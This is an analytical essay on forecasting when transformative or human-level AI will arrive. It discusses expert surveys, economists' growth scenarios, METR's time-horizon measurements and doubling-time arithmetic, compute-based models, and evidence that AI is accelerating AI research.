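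Forecasters' scores for 2025 give little help in choosing between their dates for HLMI. Forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project commented that this would "naively" suggest that HLMI was on track for 2030. But forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected it later.

Leaders in AI safety and existential risk also give fairly early dates. In a February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, 59 respondents agreed to make their answers public. About half gave a median year for AGI between roughly 2032 and 2037, and half gave a year between about 2028 and 2032 for when AGI would have a 25% chance of having arrived.

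These answers are much closer together than the AI researchers' answers about human-level AI, which range from the next few years to centuries from now. The safety leaders were forecasting an easier milestone, which may explain some of the difference. But they also work on the same problem and probably read many of the same arguments, so their 59 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be.

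Self-selection affects all of these groups. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to take up AI safety as a career, to spend an evening forecasting benchmark scores, or to keep updating a Metaculus forecast. The AI Futures Project advertised the AI Digest exercise to its readers, and several of its own staff took part. LEAP has more control over who takes part because it invites its experts, but they still have to agree to join and keep answering for months. Over a third of LEAP's original experts worked on AI policy, which may appeal most to people who think AI will matter a great deal.

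LEAP's results provide some evidence that profession, at least, makes little difference to forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between its groups of experts on questions about AI progress, and 32 of the differences were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Economists and employees of AI companies had fairly similar views, but these comparisons don't show how panel members differ from others in their profession who never joined.

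People's interest in AI could distort their forecasts, but it could also come from knowing more about the subject. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did. Readers who discount every enthusiastic group may therefore rely on people who have paid less attention to AI.

### Strong AI and ordinary growth

Some forecasters expect AI to become very capable soon but don't expect it to transform the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast both AI's capabilities and its economic effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced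 person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47.4% chance and the rapid one 14%, a combined 61.4%. Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. At that rate, the economy would take 28 years to double. Official and private forecasts are usually somewhat lower, at about 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

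The 14% for rapid progress is surprisingly high next to the LEAP experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but respondents were judging which of only three scenarios would be the best overall match. AI could come closest to the rapid scenario without meeting every part of it, just as a world with almost no progress would count as slow.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s. The median forecast for the late 2040s from the AI industry and policy professionals in the survey was 5.3%. Their median 90th-percentile forecast, which was deliberately optimistic, was 9.3%, though some individuals went much higher. These medians are all far below the 15% jump in world output that some forecasters use to define transformative AI. The economists did expect a large effect on work in the rapid scenario, with the share of adults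 working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050 and AI causing about half of the fall.

The economists attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow adoption, an aging population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. Critics are most likely to object to the last reason, because electricity and computers changed how people worked but could not do research by themselves. In some of the economic models that Karger and colleagues review, AI automates both production and research, so higher output funds more ideas, which raise output again. Growth in such models can accelerate in a way that has no precedent in the last two centuries. A few dozen Metaculus users have forecast world economic growth five years after AGI, with a median of 7.4% a year.

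Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. The economists' figures suggest why, since doubling their 14% chance of the rapid scenario and changing nothing else would raise their growth forecast for 2030 by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Arguments about adoption and automated research would therefore do more to persuade them that AI will transform the economy than evidence of faster AI progress.

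The sample is small and unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% of them completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The final sample included 69 economists, who were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location barely changed the results, but the adjustment can't correct for any opinions that made people more or less willing to take the survey.

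Growth figures can also leave out much of what AI might change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from a later wave of LEAP for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths a year by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

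## How a growth rate becomes a date, and what a slowdown would change

Some forecasts come from surveys and panels. Forecasters can also measure how fast AI is improving and calculate when it will reach a given level if the pace holds. The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs.

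### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all from software work and AI research. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer can score every answer.

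To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them. It counted only the successful attempts and took their geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For two people who take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 21 tasks without human timings, METR used researchers' estimates.

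Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. When t equals h, p is 50%. A hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

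A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies from task to task, so it isn't 50% on every one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

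The people METR timed were also new to each project. When METR tested a few coding tasks from its own work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' results were in line with the contractors' times. So an AI with a one-hour horizon can do roughly what a new freelancer does in an hour, and a long-serving employee might do the same work in ten minutes.

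### From one hour to 27

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best model managed about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Models soon began to outgrow the tasks. In January 2026, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Several models got new scores:

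| Model | Released | Horizon on original tasks | Horizon on January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated by February, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that, on these tasks, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours for work with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

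The March 2025 and November 2026 figures come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings of 4.2 months each, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6. Changing the tasks in the January revision cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because the old GPT-4 models scored lower on the new set and GPT-5 scored higher. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in that set and had estimated the times for the rest.

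Errors in the human timings probably affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for people who failed tasks and for differences in people's speed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, METR would have understated the length of those tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

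### The arithmetic

If a horizon doubles n times, it ends up 2ⁿ times as long. To find how many doublings lie between the present level and a target, one divides the target by the present level and takes the base-2 logarithm. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, about 167 hours, as their target. It is roughly six times the present 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the present level, or 6.2 doublings away. Counting from November 2026, the waits are:

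| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Adding 13.5 hours every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) | about 3 years |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months (fall 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) | about 44 years |

The last column extends the same record as a straight line. In the latest doubling, the horizon grew from 13.5 hours to 27 in 3.6 months. If it kept gaining 13.5 hours every 3.6 months, it would not reach a working year until about 2070.

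Both readings start from the same current level of AI and the same recent gain. After another 3.6 months they are still fairly close, at 40.5 hours for the straight line and 54 for the exponential. But after 22 months the straight line is at about 110 hours and the exponential is near 2,000. People tend to extrapolate in a straight line even when they know the growth rate, a habit known as exponential growth bias.

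### Which doubling time?

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date far more than an error in the starting level. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, a horizon of one working year is another 1.2 doublings away, which adds about four months at the present pace. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about eight months, if the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% one. Returning to a seven-month doubling time adds 21 months.

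The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. On its January 2026 tasks, METR got 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days starting from 2023 and 89 days starting from 2024. A doubling time of 196 days puts the working year 40 months away, and 89 days puts it 18 months away. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. A short window picks up recent changes but relies on few models, so one unusual release can move the result.

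Part of the speedup could come from the unit of measurement. The formula treats every doubling as an equal step, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through that easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, which would make growth in those years look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the later rise from one hour to 27 hours, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

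A better candidate is companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning since 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever led to success is strengthened. Kwa and colleagues thought this would probably keep growth above its old rate. They acknowledged that it might instead be a one-time boost, in which case growth would slow once companies had made the easy improvements.

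### Which horizon would be transformative?

A correct doubling time can be used to predict when AI will reach a given time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon, if any, amounts to transformative AI. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, and they had two reasons for choosing a month. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at any task they could do in a month would also be better at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also around the time a new employee starts to be useful, so an AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job as people do. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such an AI would transform society, but their forecast covered only software tasks, while Ngo's argument was about an AI that could do any kind of task.

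If a long enough software horizon is sufficient for transformative AI, the exact length required has little effect on the forecast date. At the present pace, moving the target from a working month to a working year adds about 13 months, and moving it from a year to a 40-year career adds another 19. Two people whose required horizons differ by a factor of 40 should therefore expect transformative AI less than two years apart.

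The greater worry is that no horizon on tasks like these would be enough. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. AIs also do worse on what Kwa and colleagues call messy tasks, where feedback is unclear or the AI has to look for information. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs were improving at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some reason to expect the trend to carry over, but all of those tasks had automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

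In its November update, METR tested this more directly by including work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore reach a 2,000-hour horizon on checkable software tasks and still be unable to decide which projects are worth that much time.

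### Faster than exponential

Each doubling might also take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before it, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 17 months instead of 22. If each takes 10% more, it takes about 29 months. When the doubling times shrink by 10%, they add up to only 36 months (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on), however many there are, so the horizon would be infinite by late 2029.

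If an AGI could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because no task would be too long for it. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. This follows from how the horizon is defined, so it would happen even if the underlying abilities improved at a steady pace. The data up to March 2025 showed no sign of this. An exponential fit them much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

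People usually expect shorter doubling times because AIs are beginning to speed up AI research, a feedback loop that some forecasters build into their models. Kwa and colleagues expected AIs to take over a substantial part of that research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. METR examined the loop inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

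Public data also show a speedup, at least in some fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. Those three are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that bear on the same question. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*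 (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years before. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power should instead bring smaller and smaller improvements, because each further cut of the same size in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

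One explanation for the break is that AI is now improving the methods for training AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation and thinks OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the break as two years of research producing results at once. The data points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fit this account fairly well, since pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If gw is right, the steep part of the trend should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so another year of data would help separate the two explanations.

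The break could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it and that OpenAI concedes the test set is small.

Even a real break would be hard to turn into a date, because loss leaves out everything that models learn after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, stresses that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

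Two such indices show no break like the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the loss data are better evidence that something changed at OpenAI in early 2026 than that the time horizon will start doubling faster.

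### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Growth can also slow down. The standard picture of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out nearly exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

H(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Early on, the doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ r.

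In an invented example, three trends start at one hour and at first double about every four months. One is exponential, and the others are logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 200 hours.

| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 32 | 31 | 28 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 113 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 168 |
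| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 191 |

After 20 months, the three trends stand at 32, 31 and 28 hours. METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. But after another 20 months, the exponential trend is six times as high as the lowest one.

Signs of a slowdown come late because a logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start. It halves only when the curve is halfway to the ceiling, with one doubling left. This also makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data. METR rejects logistic fits to its own record because tiny differences in the early points produce very different ceilings.

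### When will the growth flatten?

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so critics of AI extrapolations often object that growth in horizons must eventually slow. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that it might already have slowed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so their curve implied that horizons would level off at three or four hours.

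Their curve fit the past data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison was biased toward it. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. In minutes, errors on the newest models are far larger than errors on the old ones, so the fit depended mostly on a handful of recent releases. Ge and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said that data alone could not rule out either curve. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is far above their curve's ceiling. It is also above METR's original trend, which would have risen from one hour in March 2025 to about seven by then.

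The paper's second argument is stronger. Ge and colleagues modeled ability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and newer training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. When one flattens, the next can keep overall ability growing. On this view, the trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Their forecast of a plateau soon after mid-2026 does not match METR's later figures, but progress may indeed depend on such breakthroughs.

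In a reply to Ge and colleagues, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but argues that we can't infer from this when it will end. For years, official forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and it kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten sooner than they did. These cases show that people can predict the end too early, though Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed. He also gives an example of a trend that did end, in which successive kinds of engine raised the aircraft speed record until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

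Alexander thinks that someone who predicts a slowdown should explain what will cause it. Without an explanation, the best guess comes from Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the version Alexander uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress is about seven years old, so it has a 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least another two years.

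The answer depends on which trend one means. AI may well keep improving for another seven years, but its horizon may not keep doubling every 3.6 months. The faster growth that began around the start of 2024 is less than three years old, so under the same rule it has about a 40% chance of ending within two years, roughly the time the horizon needs to reach a working year.

Of the causes some skeptics give for a slowdown, limits on computing power are the easiest to quantify. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2, and they doubt that companies could repeat this many times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If that split still applies and computing power stopped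 growing tomorrow, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 7.8. A time horizon of one working year would then be four years away instead of less than two. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

The timing of data limits is harder to predict. Alexander points out that researchers keep inventing ways to generate training data and that nobody knows how long this can go on. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks whose results someone can check quickly. Programming and mathematics have many such tasks, but judging whether a new research direction was good may take years. Growth could therefore flatten in some kinds of work while continuing in others.

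Research may also bring diminishing returns, but METR found no strong sign of this so far in its assessment of Anthropic. That makes an imminent slowdown from this cause less likely, although the missing evidence makes it hard to judge how much less.

The writer Ramez Naam argues instead that the trend was never a good guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI saw in its own work, which would put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. The gap is smaller when OpenAI's figure is compared with METR's own measurements. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's measured 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over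 five hours, roughly 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the rest of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff gave to AI were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. But real work includes dead ends and badly specified requests, so not all of the gap is a flaw in the data.

Even a 133-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given level about two years after the extrapolation did. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that finding holds up, it would change the dates much more, because with a longer doubling time the gap would keep widening. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, which is a short period for estimating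 a growth rate.

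## How individual forecasters reach their dates

Forecasters can use a growth rate to estimate when AI will reach some measured level, but they still have to judge which level matters and whether AI will change the trend by speeding up its own development. A few have published those judgments and their reasons, and several of them changed their dates more than once in 2026.

### Pricing the computation

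In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then used the falling cost of computing to project when companies could afford that much.

Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for training came largely from biology. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the first 32 years of life last about a billion seconds, so growing up takes something like 10²⁴ operations. Counting every nervous system since neurons first evolved gives about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave both extremes little weight. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had already taken about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and was nowhere near human ability. Cotra put most of the probability on estimates in between, based on how much training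 a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need.

What companies could afford in a given year was a product of three trends:

affordable computation = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

In round numbers close to Cotra's, operations per dollar double every two and a half years, better algorithms improve efficiency at the same rate, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these give 1.3 doublings of effective computation a year, or a tenfold increase about every two and a half years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that companies can afford the computation it requires by then. Cotra put that chance at 50% by about 2050.

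If the method's estimate of the requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date still moves by less than eight years, as long as spending keeps growing. But the method doesn't account for AI that speeds up AI research before becoming transformative itself.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she required less of a transformative model. If an AI that can do AI research soon leads to AI that can do other work, the first model may only need to learn tasks that come in short pieces with quick feedback. Learning such tasks takes far less computation than learning tasks whose results appear months later.

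In a conversation published in November 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch) gave their median estimates for when AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo said 2027, Cotra 2036 and Erdil 2063. Kokotajlo thought that models like GPT-4 lacked little beyond the ability to pursue a goal for a long time, that companies would train them to do it, and that the resulting agents would accelerate research. Cotra expected a similar path but thought long tasks would be harder to learn. Erdil expected many further obstacles, some not yet visible, and doubted that better software could make up for limited hardware and data.

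Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo moved to later dates for a while, then returned to 2027. Cotra, now at METR, has also revised several times, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the changes. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, a single METR measurement put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra was guessing over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January guess, although it comes from different and harder tasks.

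### Inside the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, and they forecast with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Switching to an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power raises effective compute as much as using ten times as many chips.

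Each forecaster enters estimates of how fast AI companies' computing power and staff will grow, how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and how AI's skills improve as effective compute rises. The two skills that matter most are coding and research taste, which is the judgment to pick worthwhile experiments and learn the right things from them.

When effective compute goes up, AIs get better at coding, so researchers can set up more experiments, as long as they have enough computing power to run them. The AIs also develop better research taste, so each experiment teaches more. The findings make software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. In August 2026 the forecasters added a delay, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a software improvement. The delay makes the fastest accelerations less likely.

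To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters also have to estimate how much effective compute it requires. The original model used METR's time horizons. A forecaster chose the horizon that an automated coder would need and extended the trend until it reached that horizon. But nobody knows which horizon is needed, and forecasters disagree about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate. Different assumptions about that acceleration can change the date enormously.

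Cotra gives a reason why the required horizon may not be very long. An elementary school test with 100 questions is a set of 100 tasks that take 30 seconds each, and a software project that takes a team a year may be a set of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AIs that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

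In August the forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement, revenue and coding uplift. The uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. They prefer this measure because the level that corresponds to an automated coder is easier to estimate. In the simplest version, the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

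log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028 for the automated coder. The inputs are rough. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 in April. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would move the forecast a year later, to May 2029. Keeping the uplift at 2 but using a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to what the employee surveys suggest, would move it earlier, to November 2027.

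Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement less encouraging.

### Four forecasts in a year

The simulation turns these uncertain inputs into a spread of dates, which each forecaster then adjusts for anything the model leaves out. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10–90% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Ranges this wide allow both for present trends continuing and for AI research stalling for generations.

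Their medians for the automated coder have since moved steadily earlier:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April move mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had released its enlarged task set, and new models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

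Under plain exponential growth, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the forecast by about 15 months over ten doublings, while cutting the required horizon by two-thirds shortens it by a little over six. So even in this group, most of the change in dates probably came from the estimated growth rate, not from a new view of what an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner, while noting that many other researchers expected it later.

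Kokotajlo and Lifland described their August changes, which came with the new uplift and revenue methods, as small. Kokotajlo's 10–90% range for the automated coder was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. They agreed closely about the earliest plausible date, but Lifland thought it much more likely that something would hold AI back for decades. Halstead was in between, with a median of January 2029 and a 90% point in 2050. Some of the apparent change since January may come from the forecasters' decision in August to assume that nobody slows AI development.

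In November all of them concluded that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which comes after the automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed even more, since in August his median for even the automated coder was January 2030. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

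The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

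The public part of METR's case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence for a steady acceleration comes from models that Anthropic kept for internal use. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

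The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

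METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is even harder to assess. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers, and METR warned that much of the removed material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025.

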